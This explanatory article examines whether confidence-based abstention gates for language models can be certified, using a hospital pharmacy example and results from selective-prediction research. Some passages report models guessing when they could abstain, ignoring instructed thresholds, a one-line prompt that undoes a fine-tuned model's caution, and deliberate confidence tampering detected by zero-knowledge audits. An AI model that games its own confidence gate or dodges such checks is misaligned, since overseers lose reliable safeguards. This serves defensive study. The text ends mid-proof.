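# Can an abstention guarantee be verified when it triggers on the model's own confidence?

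## Abstention gates, confidence scores and safety functions

An abstention gate is a rule that releases a model's answer if a confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise withholds it and starts a fallback, such as handing the question to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option, and have studied it since the 1950s, first for pattern recognition and more recently for language models.

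Suppose a hospital pharmacy plans to use a language model to answer staff questions about drug interactions. The model gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software shows the answer only if the score is at least 0.8. Otherwise the question goes to the duty pharmacist. Before the system goes live, a safety officer has to certify in writing that the arrangement is safe. She can easily check that the software never shows an answer scored below 0.8. But she also needs to know how often the answers it does show are wrong, and the score comes from the same model whose errors the gate has to stop. How much of this can she check, how can she check it, and what does she have to assume?

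### The parts of a gate

Write *f* for the predictor, the model that turns an input *x* into an answer *f*(*x*). Write *s*(*x*) for the confidence score and θ for the threshold. The rule is then:

output(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *s*(*x*) ≥ θ, and the fallback otherwise.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote the rule in this form for image classifiers and described a gate's performance by two numbers. The answer rate, which they call coverage, is the share of inputs the gate lets through. The error among answers, which they call selective risk, is the share of released answers that are wrong. Raising θ lowers the answer rate and, if the score is a good predictor of correctness, also lowers the error among answers.

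An image classifier's confidence score is usually its largest softmax output. Softmax converts the network's final outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a language model, a developer has more options. She can use the probability the model gave to its own words, sample several answers and count how many agree, or train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. She can also ask the model how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has a model place its confidence in an earlier answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". All of these scores depend on the model. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes this explicit by writing the gate's scoring function as *g*(*x*, *f*), where the model *f* is one of the inputs.

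The accuracy of a gate's released answers depends a good deal on which score it uses. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) compared two gates on the same diffusion language model, using 400 school-level arithmetic problems with noise added to the wording. With no gate, the model got 37.2% right. When each gate released answers to half of the problems, 42.5% of the released answers were right with the gate that used the model's ordinary confidence, and 50.5% with the gate that used a probe. Both gates applied their rule correctly, so the whole difference came from the scores, and about half of the answers released by the better gate were still wrong.

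Some systems have no separate score to inspect. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) distinguishes abstention attached to a model from abstention merged into it, where "I don't know" is an output the model has learned to give. The pharmacy's gate is attached, so its parts can at least be examined separately.

### Chow's rule and the price of abstaining

What would the best possible gate look like? The classic answer comes from Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Let *q*(*x*) be the model's competence on *x*, its actual probability of answering correctly. Say that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs a fixed price *c*. Answering then costs 1 − *q*(*x*) on average, and abstaining costs *c* for certain. So the cheapest policy is to answer when

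*q*(*x*) > 1 − *c*

and to abstain when the inequality runs the other way. At equality it makes no difference. If calling the pharmacist costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.8.

Recent work on language models uses the same arithmetic, usually with points in place of costs. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) sets a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Answering scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, which exceeds 0.4 when *q* is above 0.7. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose test instructions under which the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, and *q* − 9(1 − *q*) is positive exactly when *q* exceeds 0.9.

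A safety officer may not have a penalty for abstaining to put into the formula, such as the one Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine setting for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. She is more likely to have a maximum error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best rule has the same form either way. A designer can set a penalty for abstaining, cap the error rate among answers and maximise the answer rate, or fix the answer rate and minimise the error rate. In all three cases, the best gate sets a cutoff on the true risk of error, with at most some randomising for inputs exactly at the cutoff. The cutoff need not equal the cap. A gate held to 3% error among answers can release some answers with a risk above 3%, because safer answers lower the average.

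All of this assumes that *q*(*x*) is known. For a real model it isn't, so a real gate uses an estimate, *s*(*x*), instead. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) examined the effect of estimation errors on two overlapping classes, with the estimated probability too high for one and too low for the other. Chow's rule, applied to these estimates, accepts cases of the first class that it should reject and rejects cases of the second that it should accept. Moving the single threshold corrects one error but worsens the other.

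Their remedy was a separate threshold for each class. They tested it on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England, sorting pixels into five kinds of field. It was more accurate than Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20%. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for the comparison, and five adjustable thresholds will fit a sample at least as well as one. The argument about overlapping classes does not depend on this result.

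Franc and colleagues show that a confidence score is good enough if it puts inputs in the same order as their true risk. A score that gives 0.99 where the truth is 0.9, and 0.9 where the truth is 0.7, is wrong everywhere but does no harm if whoever sets the threshold allows for the error. In the example of Fumera and colleagues, the estimates change the order, so no single threshold can restore the best gate.

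Merging the gate into the model does not remove the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read a target *p* in the prompt and decide whether to answer or abstain, with rewards that make it optimal to answer when *q*(*x*) > *p*. They describe the accuracy that would follow as "idealized behavior, not an empirical guarantee", and their measurements support that caveat. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target but fell nine percentage points short of it at the highest setting.

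A score is calibrated if, among answers scored *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

Ranking is how well the score places correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that is right nine times in ten and always reports 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless to a gate because every answer gets the same one. Rabanser points out that stretching or squeezing the scale can't fix poor ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

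### A thousand questions

Return to the pharmacy, and suppose the officer has 1,000 questions with known correct answers. The model, left to answer them all, would get 100 wrong, so the base error rate is 10%. With the gate on, the counts come out like this:

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 835 | 165 | 1,000 |

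The answer rate is 835/1,000, or 83.5%. The error rate among answers is 25/835, or about 3.0%. The miss rate, the share of would-be wrong answers that the gate releases, is 25/100, or 25%.

The last two figures describe the same 25 mistakes, and they make very different impressions. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 97% of released answers are correct. A critic could say, as truthfully, that a quarter of the model's errors get through. A simple identity connects them. The number of wrong answers released is the miss rate times the number of wrong answers, and the number of answers released is the answer rate times the number of questions. Divide one by the other, and the number of questions cancels:

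error among answers = miss rate × base error rate / answer rate.

Here that is 0.25 × 0.10 / 0.835 = 0.03, as it should be.

The identity implies that a gate lowers the error rate among answers below the base error rate exactly when its miss rate is below its answer rate. A gate that withheld 165 of the 1,000 questions at random would release 83.5% of both the wrong and the right answers, and the error rate among answers would stay at 10%. The identity also shows that a low error rate among answers can depend on easy questions. Suppose the base error rate doubles to 20% and the original gate still releases a quarter of the wrong answers and nine-tenths of the right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it now releases 50 wrong answers and 720 right ones, so the error rate among answers is 6.5%.

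Whether the gate is worth having again depends on how bad a call on the pharmacist is compared with an error. With the gate there are 25 errors and 165 calls, and without it there are 100 errors. If a call is *c* times as bad as an error, then by Chow's accounting the gate is worth having when 25 + 165*c* is less than 100, which means when *c* is less than about 0.45.

To fill in the table, the officer has to know what the model would have answered to the withheld questions and whether those answers would have been right. She cannot learn this from day-to-day use. She needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held out from the model's training and used to choose the threshold and test the result. Despite its name, a calibration set can be used to choose a threshold for a score that is not calibrated.

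Results from the calibration set carry over to later questions only if the two are alike in the right way, and the usual condition is that they are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so swapping a calibration example with a later one would not change any of the probabilities. A random sample from the same stream of questions that the gate will receive meets this condition, but questions invented by the vendor's staff probably don't.

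### The pressure switch

People who call an abstention gate a safety function are borrowing a term from engineering. The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the international standard for electronic safety systems, describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". Its example is a heat sensor in an electric motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats. A safety function has a defined trigger and a defined action that brings the system to a safe state or keeps it there. Engineers grade these functions by integrity level, based on how much risk reduction is claimed for them.

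Suppose a chemical reactor has a control system that runs the process using its own instruments, and a pressure switch with a separate sensor. The switch shuts the feed valve when the pressure passes a set point. If the control system goes wrong and lets the pressure climb, the switch still works because the fault does not affect it.

On paper, an abstention gate looks much like a safety function. When the confidence score falls below a set point, the software withholds the answer and the pharmacist takes over. The likeness is weakest on independence. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, says in its guidance that protective systems should be sufficiently independent of the control system, and that where the two share components, designers should deal with the failures that could disable both at once. An abstention gate that triggers on the model's own confidence shares nearly everything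 with the model it guards. If the model has thoroughly learned a false fact about a drug, the training that produces the wrong answer can also produce a high confidence score.

HSE also wants measurement to be as direct as possible. It gives the example of a stirrer that keeps a reactor evenly cooled. If the blades fall off, a sensor on the shaft's speed will still read normal, but a torque sensor will show the loss. A confidence score is closer to the shaft speed, because it usually goes along with being right but can stay high when the model is wrong. *Unsure but Certain* shows in its arithmetic experiment that a score drawn from the model can still carry information. A gate that lacks independence is therefore not worthless, but it needs separate evidence that its score is informative.

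The fallback is also part of the safety function. When the action depends on a person, HSE counts that person as part of the safety system, and says that the typical assumption for a well-designed system is that the person will fail to act correctly once in ten demands. That figure comes from industrial plant and may not suit a pharmacist. If it did, the fallback would mishandle 16 or 17 of the 165 withheld questions, which is not small compared with the 25 errors that the gate released.

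Safety engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system matches its specification, from validation, which shows that it does what its users need. The officer can verify the pharmacy's gate in an afternoon. She feeds in scores of 0.79 and 0.80 and checks the screen, then disconnects the scoring code and checks that questions still reach the pharmacist. But a gate wired to a random number generator would pass all these tests, and the statement she has to sign, that the gate is safe, combines four separate claims. For the pressure switch, verification and validation are closely related because the specification sets a pressure, and pressure is the hazard. A technician applies a known pressure, measured with a reference gauge, and sees the valve close. The pharmacy's specification sets a score, so meeting it doesn't show that the gate stops wrong answers, which are the hazard.

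## What testing the gate directly can establish

The four claims in the safety officer's statement are these:

- Claim A: whenever the score is below the threshold, the software withholds the answer and starts the fallback.
- Claim B: the score comes from the deployed model, and belongs to this question and this answer.
- Claim C: on the kind of questions she tested, low scores pick out wrong answers.
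- Claim D: low scores still pick out wrong answers once the system is in use.

She can test claim A about as directly as a technician tests a pressure switch. Such a test is valuable, and some designers build their gates specifically to allow it.

### One number to compare

The gate is easier to test than the language model because its decision to show an answer depends on a single number, while the model can receive more questions than anyone could try. If the code treats all numbers alike and handles 0.79 and 0.80 correctly, it handles the rest correctly too. The threshold is in a settings file, so the officer can read it, change it without retraining the model, and repeat her tests after every update. Raising it can only remove answers from the screen. If the software logs each score with the resulting decision, an auditor who knows no pharmacology can later check every decision the gate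 has made.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, built a gate along these lines. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions about short videos. It had to reply in a fixed format, with separate fields for the answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, a flag for abstaining and the frames that supported the answer. A program outside the model then withheld the answer if it could not parse the reply, if the answer was empty, or if the confidence was missing or below the threshold. The program recorded the model's abstention flag but did not act on it. Ortiz describes abstention under this arrangement as "fully controlled and auditable by the system designer".

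In a test on 300 questions, raising the gate's threshold from zero to 0.71 reduced the number of wrong answers it released from about 70 to 18, a miss rate of roughly 26%. At zero, it released 296 answers, of which 23.6% were wrong. At 0.71, it released 191, of which 9.4% were wrong.

The threshold gave only coarse control because Gemini reported just a handful of confidence values, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removed two answers, and raising it to 0.92 removed another 137. Of the 52 answers that remained, one was wrong, an error rate of 1.9%.

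The audit trail supports claim A. The fall from 70 errors to 18 supports claim C, and measuring it required 300 questions with known answers. Ortiz distinguishes between these two claims and makes no promise about claim D. The paper calls the control "not epistemic" because the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 when it saw only about a third as many frames.

### Failing closed

To test claim A properly, the officer has to try scores on either side of the threshold and also deliberately cause missing or invalid scores, because the most likely bugs involve those. These cases show whether the gate fails closed, meaning that it withholds the answer whenever something has gone wrong with the score.

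The rule can be written as "withhold if the score is below 0.8" or "release if the score is at least 0.8", and for ordinary numbers the two versions are equivalent. But suppose the score is the share of sampled answers that agree, and no samples come back. Dividing zero by zero can produce a special value called "not a number", which makes both comparisons false. The first version then releases the answer, while the second withholds it.

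Like the first version, Ortiz's formula lists reasons to withhold and releases everything else. It catches a missing confidence, but a confidence of 90 from a model that mistakenly reported a percentage would pass at every threshold. A safer rule would release an answer only when the score is a number between 0 and 1 and at least as high as the threshold.

The gate's timing also needs testing. Many chat interfaces show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but a score based on the whole answer can't be computed until the model has finished. If the interface shows text before the score is ready, staff can read the answer before the gate acts. The officer should also look for ways around the gate, such as a saved answer that reappears when someone repeats a question.

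With an external gate, all this is ordinary software testing, and a careful team can finish it with high confidence. These tests provide no evidence for or against claims C and D, because the tester supplies the scores and never needs to know whether an answer is right.

### When the model does its own abstaining

A developer can also put the rule in the prompt instead of in an external program, for example "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". The model then has to estimate its confidence, compare the estimate with 75% and act on the result. There is no code to inspect, so even claim A has to be tested by experiment.

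Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran such an experiment on four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, testing each family at three stages of training, for 12 models in total. The models answered short factual questions under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above *t*.

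With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. That increase doesn't show that the gate had started to work, because abstention should also rise with *t*, and it didn't. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

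An abstention rate above 90% has little room to rise, so the flat response is weaker evidence than it looks. But Moon also tried the line on other models, and in four that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, raising *t* added at most 3.4 points to the abstention rate.

A stricter check compares a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that declines a question at *t* = 0.5 must put its chance of being right at 0.5 or less, so it should also decline at 0.9. Moon looked for questions that a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one. Without the extra line, such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for the worst model. Stating a different threshold might change a model's estimate of its own answer, which would explain some of the reversals, but a gate whose estimate changes with its threshold is still unreliable.

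To test whether the models simply couldn't estimate their chances of being correct, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where a model that applies the rule exactly scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.037. Two of the four model families gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so their scores don't cleanly measure whether they can apply the rule to a given probability. When the prompt contained only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182, which is still low.

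*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a four-phase study with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the researchers read their confidence from the probabilities of the options. The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did.

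That correlation left open whether confidence causes abstention. For the third phase, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could alter. They averaged its activity on questions where it was confident, subtracted the average for questions where it was not, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the new questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. The questions' wording had not changed, so this is good evidence that an internal confidence signal drives abstention.

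A signal can drive abstention even if it predicts errors poorly. When the researchers raised Gemma's answer rate from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so withholding most of its answers had improved accuracy by only about five points. GPT-4o's own choices in the second phase left wrong answers on 13.4% of all questions, not much better than the roughly 15.8% expected from withholding the same number of answers at random. Yet GPT-4o's option probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. An external gate using those probabilities could probably have left far fewer wrong answers while withholding the same number of answers overall.

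In the fourth phase, which tested instructed thresholds, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. When it had 80% confidence in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Raising the threshold by another 31 points only increased its chance of abstaining from half to a little under three-quarters. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the rule should have answered every question.

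The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on everything at a threshold of 100%. This was sensible in a study of confidence, but in a safety function the trigger would depend on phrasing and need a new test whenever someone edits the prompt.

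Training can help a model follow a confidence threshold, but it can also hide the model's failure to do so. Moon fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in the training data, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but when Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before each question, it answered at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same sentence undid its caution too. Moon tried only one training method, mainly on one model. The models that He and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning did follow their targets, though imperfectly. Still, a pharmacist could easily ask for a short answer, and testing the threshold alone would not have revealed the effect of that request.

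For comparison, Moon also built an external gate, which used the model's answer to a separate question. In a fresh conversation, Moon asked the model whether its original answer was correct and read the probability it gave to "correct". Moon adjusted this probability using labelled questions and released the original answer if the adjusted value exceeded *t*. At *t* = 0.5, the gate released answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75 it released answers to 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9 to 4%, of which 89% were right. With this gate, the answer rate cannot rise as *t* increases, because any score above a higher threshold is also above a lower one.

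Those accuracies come from a gate that Moon adjusted on the same kinds of questions it then answered. When Moon adjusted the gate on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and used it on another, PopQA, the gate at *t* = 0.75 answered 29% of questions and scored worse than if it had abstained on all of them. Claim D was therefore false, even though claim A was true because the gate applied the comparison with *t* correctly throughout.

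An external gate can be less accurate than one the model executes itself. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models, each trained for one fixed penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalty for errors was high. The main advantage of an external gate is that someone can establish claim A by reading and testing a short program. For a model-executed gate, establishing even claim A takes thousands of questions, and the result may not hold if the wording changes.

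### Counting what gets through

When a commercial model decides for itself whether to abstain, an outsider can only count outcomes. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. Its main index penalises a model for guessing when it could abstain. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

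Even some of the strongest models guess more often than they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at maximum reasoning effort.

These rates are close to miss rates but tend to be lower. When a model abstains, nobody sees the answer it would have given, so the firm has to count every abstention as an avoided error, even though some of those answers would have been right. The pharmacy's gate has a miss rate of 25%, but the firm's formula would count all 165 withheld answers as avoided errors and give 25/(25 + 165), or about 13%. The published figure is therefore a minimum, so GPT-6.2 Astra released at least 59% of its would-be errors on these questions.

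A low rate does not guarantee a low error rate among answers, because that error also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. If a model with a rate of 4% answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it answers 4% of the other 40 wrongly, or 1.6 questions, and the error among its answers is 1.6/61.6, about 2.6%. If it answers only 20 correctly, the same rate produces 3.2 wrong answers, and the error among its answers is about 14%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a high rate, has the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

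The rate can also change a lot between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. A measured rate is therefore evidence for claim C only for the model, setting and population of questions tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the officer has to measure again. The benchmark's general-knowledge questions are also not a sample of what pharmacists ask.

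### Where the score comes from

Even a design made in good faith can violate Claim B. To compare Gemini's stated confidence with the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, Ortiz obtained the probabilities through a second call to the model with a simpler prompt. On the same videos and questions, the model was right about 76% of the time in the first call and 82% in the second, so it must have given different answers to some questions. A gate that used the second call's score to decide whether to release the first call's answer would sometimes be using the score for a different answer. Similarly, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, on 18% of the questions, adding the option to abstain changed which of the four real answers GPT-4o rated highest.

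If the pharmacy runs the model itself, it can test claim B with ordinary engineering checks. Its engineers can confirm that each score refers to the exact answer on the screen, record a fingerprint of the model's weights with every answer, and rerun a sample of logged questions to see whether the scores match, apart from small numerical differences. If a vendor runs the model and keeps the weights secret, the officer sees only the score and has to trust the vendor about where it came from.

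In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) designed a cryptographic check for that situation. They were concerned that a company could secretly lower its model's confidence on certain people's cases and turn them away, giving caution as the reason. The check uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

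The company first commits to its model, which is like sealing the weights in an envelope that it can't reopen and change. An auditor supplies a reference set of labelled examples. For each example, the company proves that the sealed model produces a particular set of probabilities. The highest of these is the confidence score, and the label shows whether the prediction is right. The protocol then sorts the examples into bins by score and keeps three hidden totals for each bin: the number of examples *N*, the sum of their scores *S* and the number of correct predictions *K*. Finally, the company proves that every bin satisfies

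|*K* − *S*| ≤ α*N*,

where α is a tolerance that everyone knows. Dividing by *N* shows what this means: in each bin, average confidence and accuracy differ by at most α. The auditor learns only whether all the bins passed.

Suppose 50 examples have scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the scores add up to 42.5, and α is 0.1. The bin passes if the number of correct predictions is within 5 of 42.5, so it passes with 46 correct and fails with 30.

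An accuracy test could not replace the check, because tampering with a model's confidence can leave its accuracy almost unchanged. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues made an image classifier deliberately underconfident about willow trees. Its overall accuracy fell only from 83.98% to 83.92%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.18. In the bin that the tampering targeted, the gap was 0.58, which the check would catch at any sensible tolerance.

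For small models that classified records in a table, the proofs took less than a second per reference example on a laptop. An age classifier for photographs took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per example, so a reference set of 1,000 would need almost four days. Current language models are far larger than that classifier. Better hardware and smaller reference sets would help, but the published measurements do not show that the method is practical for the pharmacy's model.

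If the company passes, the auditor knows with cryptographic certainty that the scores on the reference set came from the sealed model, and that they were calibrated to within α in every bin. The company could still serve a different model after the audit, so to extend the first guarantee to a later answer, it would have to attach a new proof to that answer, tied to the same sealed model.

The second guarantee does not extend beyond the reference set. A bin with no examples passes automatically, because both sides of the inequality are zero. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected examples from their reference sets, the tampering became steadily harder to detect. They acknowledge the limitation that the reference set has to cover the region where something might be wrong. For the pharmacy, a set of questions about common drugs would leave the scores for rare ones unchecked.

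Even on the reference set, the check measures only calibration, and a calibrated score can be useless to a gate. A model that always reports 0.9 and is right nine times in ten would pass with α close to zero. Averages within a bin can also hide differences between types of question. A bin might contain equal numbers of questions about common and rare drugs, with the model reporting 0.85 on all of them. If it is right on every question about common drugs but only 70% of those about rare ones, its average accuracy is 85% and the bin passes perfectly. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 then releases every answer in the bin, including the 30% of rare-drug answers that are wrong.

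## What a confidence score can and cannot say about competence

Claim C, that low scores pick out wrong answers, depends on what the score measures, and the scores in common use measure different things.

### Four kinds of score

The cheapest score uses probabilities that the model produces anyway. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. For an answer of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

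exp[(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*].

Taking the mean keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long, and the exponential returns the result to a scale from 0 to 1. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores about 0.71. But the score depends on wording as well as content. A model may put nearly all its probability on one painkiller but split it between two names for that drug, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen". Each name then gets a probability of about a half, so the score is low even though the choice of drug is nearly certain.

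Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. The software asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second model sorts the answers into groups, putting two together if each implies the other. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per question. If all ten mean the same thing, their entropy *H* is 0. If they split into groups of seven, two and one, *H* is about 0.80, and if no two agree, it is about 2.3. A gate releases an answer when *H* is low. Agreement between samples is a simpler score that measures the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.7 for the seven, two and one split.

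A developer can also ask the model how likely it is to be correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. In one, the model states its probability of answering the question correctly. In the other, the model replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it can answer correctly, and the software reads the probability of "Yes".

The last kind of score is a probe. As the model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe that Phillips and colleagues used multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

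score = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*w*·*h* + *b*)]).

The weights *w* and the constant *b* were fitted to labelled examples so that the score would be high for questions the model had answered correctly and low for the rest.

Token probability, semantic entropy and agreement all measure spread, meaning how far the model's output is scattered over different answers, and their formulas don't refer to the truth. A correctness probe does depend on the truth, through the labels that the developer fits it to. Access to the model's internal activity isn't enough to create that dependence. Phillips and colleagues trained a second probe of the same design to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low, and that probe estimates spread. Stated confidence fits neither category, because it is text that the model has learned to write, and the model's training may or may not have tied it to accuracy.

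These numbers are all distinct from competence, which Yang and colleagues estimated by asking each question 100 times and counting the right answers. If 60 are right, competence is about 0.6. A score for the question could estimate this perfectly and still leave the gate unable to determine whether the answer given is one of the 60 or one of the 40. For that, the score has to take the particular answer into account. In *Unsure but Certain*, a probe that read only the model's activity on the question had an AUROC of 0.647, and adding the model's activity on the answer raised this to 0.720.

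### Why calibration is not enough

If a model is right nine times in ten and always reports 0.9 confidence, an abstention gate cannot use that score to separate questions to answer from questions to decline, even if the model has exactly a 0.9 chance of being right on each question.

Now suppose the competence of the pharmacy's model varies. Of 1,200 questions, 1,000 are about common drugs, where the model is right 98% of the time, and 200 are about rare drugs, where it is right half the time. It makes 20 errors on common drugs and 100 on rare ones, so it is still right 90% of the time overall, and a score of 0.9 on every question is still calibrated. A gate set at 0.85 releases all 1,200 answers, including the 100 wrong ones about rare drugs.

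When competence varies like this, a better score is possible. A score of 0.98 for common drugs and 0.5 for rare ones would also be calibrated, and the same gate would then release 1,000 answers with 20 errors. Two scores for the same model and questions can therefore both be calibrated even if one has an AUROC of 0.5 and the other about 0.87.

In real models too, a confidence score can become better calibrated without getting better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Unsure but Certain* tested temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. On arithmetic problems with noisy wording, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.610 to 0.133, but the AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, stayed at 0.575. The best-calibrated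 score in the comparison came from a detector of typing errors in the question, and it ranked answers little better than chance.

Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's probability of "Yes" as its confidence score on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The average squared difference between score and competence was 0.601, far worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. They then applied isotonic regression, which fits labelled examples with a curve that may rise or stay level but never fall, and the error dropped to 0.028. But such a curve can't reverse the order of any two questions, though it can give them the same score. A constant score near zero would also do well on this measure if a model nearly always got the questions wrong.

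Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain why such repairs improve a gate so little. They compare each gate with an ideal one that releases every right answer before any wrong one. The pharmacy's model is right on 90% of questions, so an ideal gate could release 83.5% of its answers without error. The actual gate has a 3% error rate when it releases the same share, a gap of three percentage points.

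Let φ be any strictly increasing rescaling of the score. Then *s*(*x*) ≥ θ exactly when φ(*s*(*x*)) ≥ φ(θ), so a gate that uses the rescaled score and threshold releases exactly the same answers, and the gap can't change. Rescaling can still help in choosing a threshold, since it can make a score of 0.8 mean roughly an 80% chance of being right, but it doesn't change which sets of answers the gate can release.

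Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it can change how inputs rank by confidence, though only when there are three or more possible answers. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. Before scaling, the first input has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. After the outputs are divided by 3, the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. They argue that such swaps are too rare to help much, and their measurements support this. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, temperature scaling made three image classifiers better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks shrank the gap most, because it reorders the pictures. A small trial with the language model Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern.

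Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test that the pharmacy's engineers could copy if they can access the model's internal activity. Using labelled questions, the engineers would train a small network to predict the model's errors from that activity. If the network predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the confidence score omits information that a better score could use. Rabanser and Papernot found little room for improvement on CIFAR-10, which has only ten image classes, but a lot on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. Finding no improvement is less informative, since a different network might have found some.

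### What a perfect gate would need

*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows when a gate that uses only a score *R* can be right every time. Let *Y* be 1 if the gate should release the answer and 0 if it should withhold it. The gate can always be right if and only if *R* determines *Y*, which means that answers with the same score must be either all safe to release or all unsafe, apart from cases with probability zero.

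The proof has two short steps:

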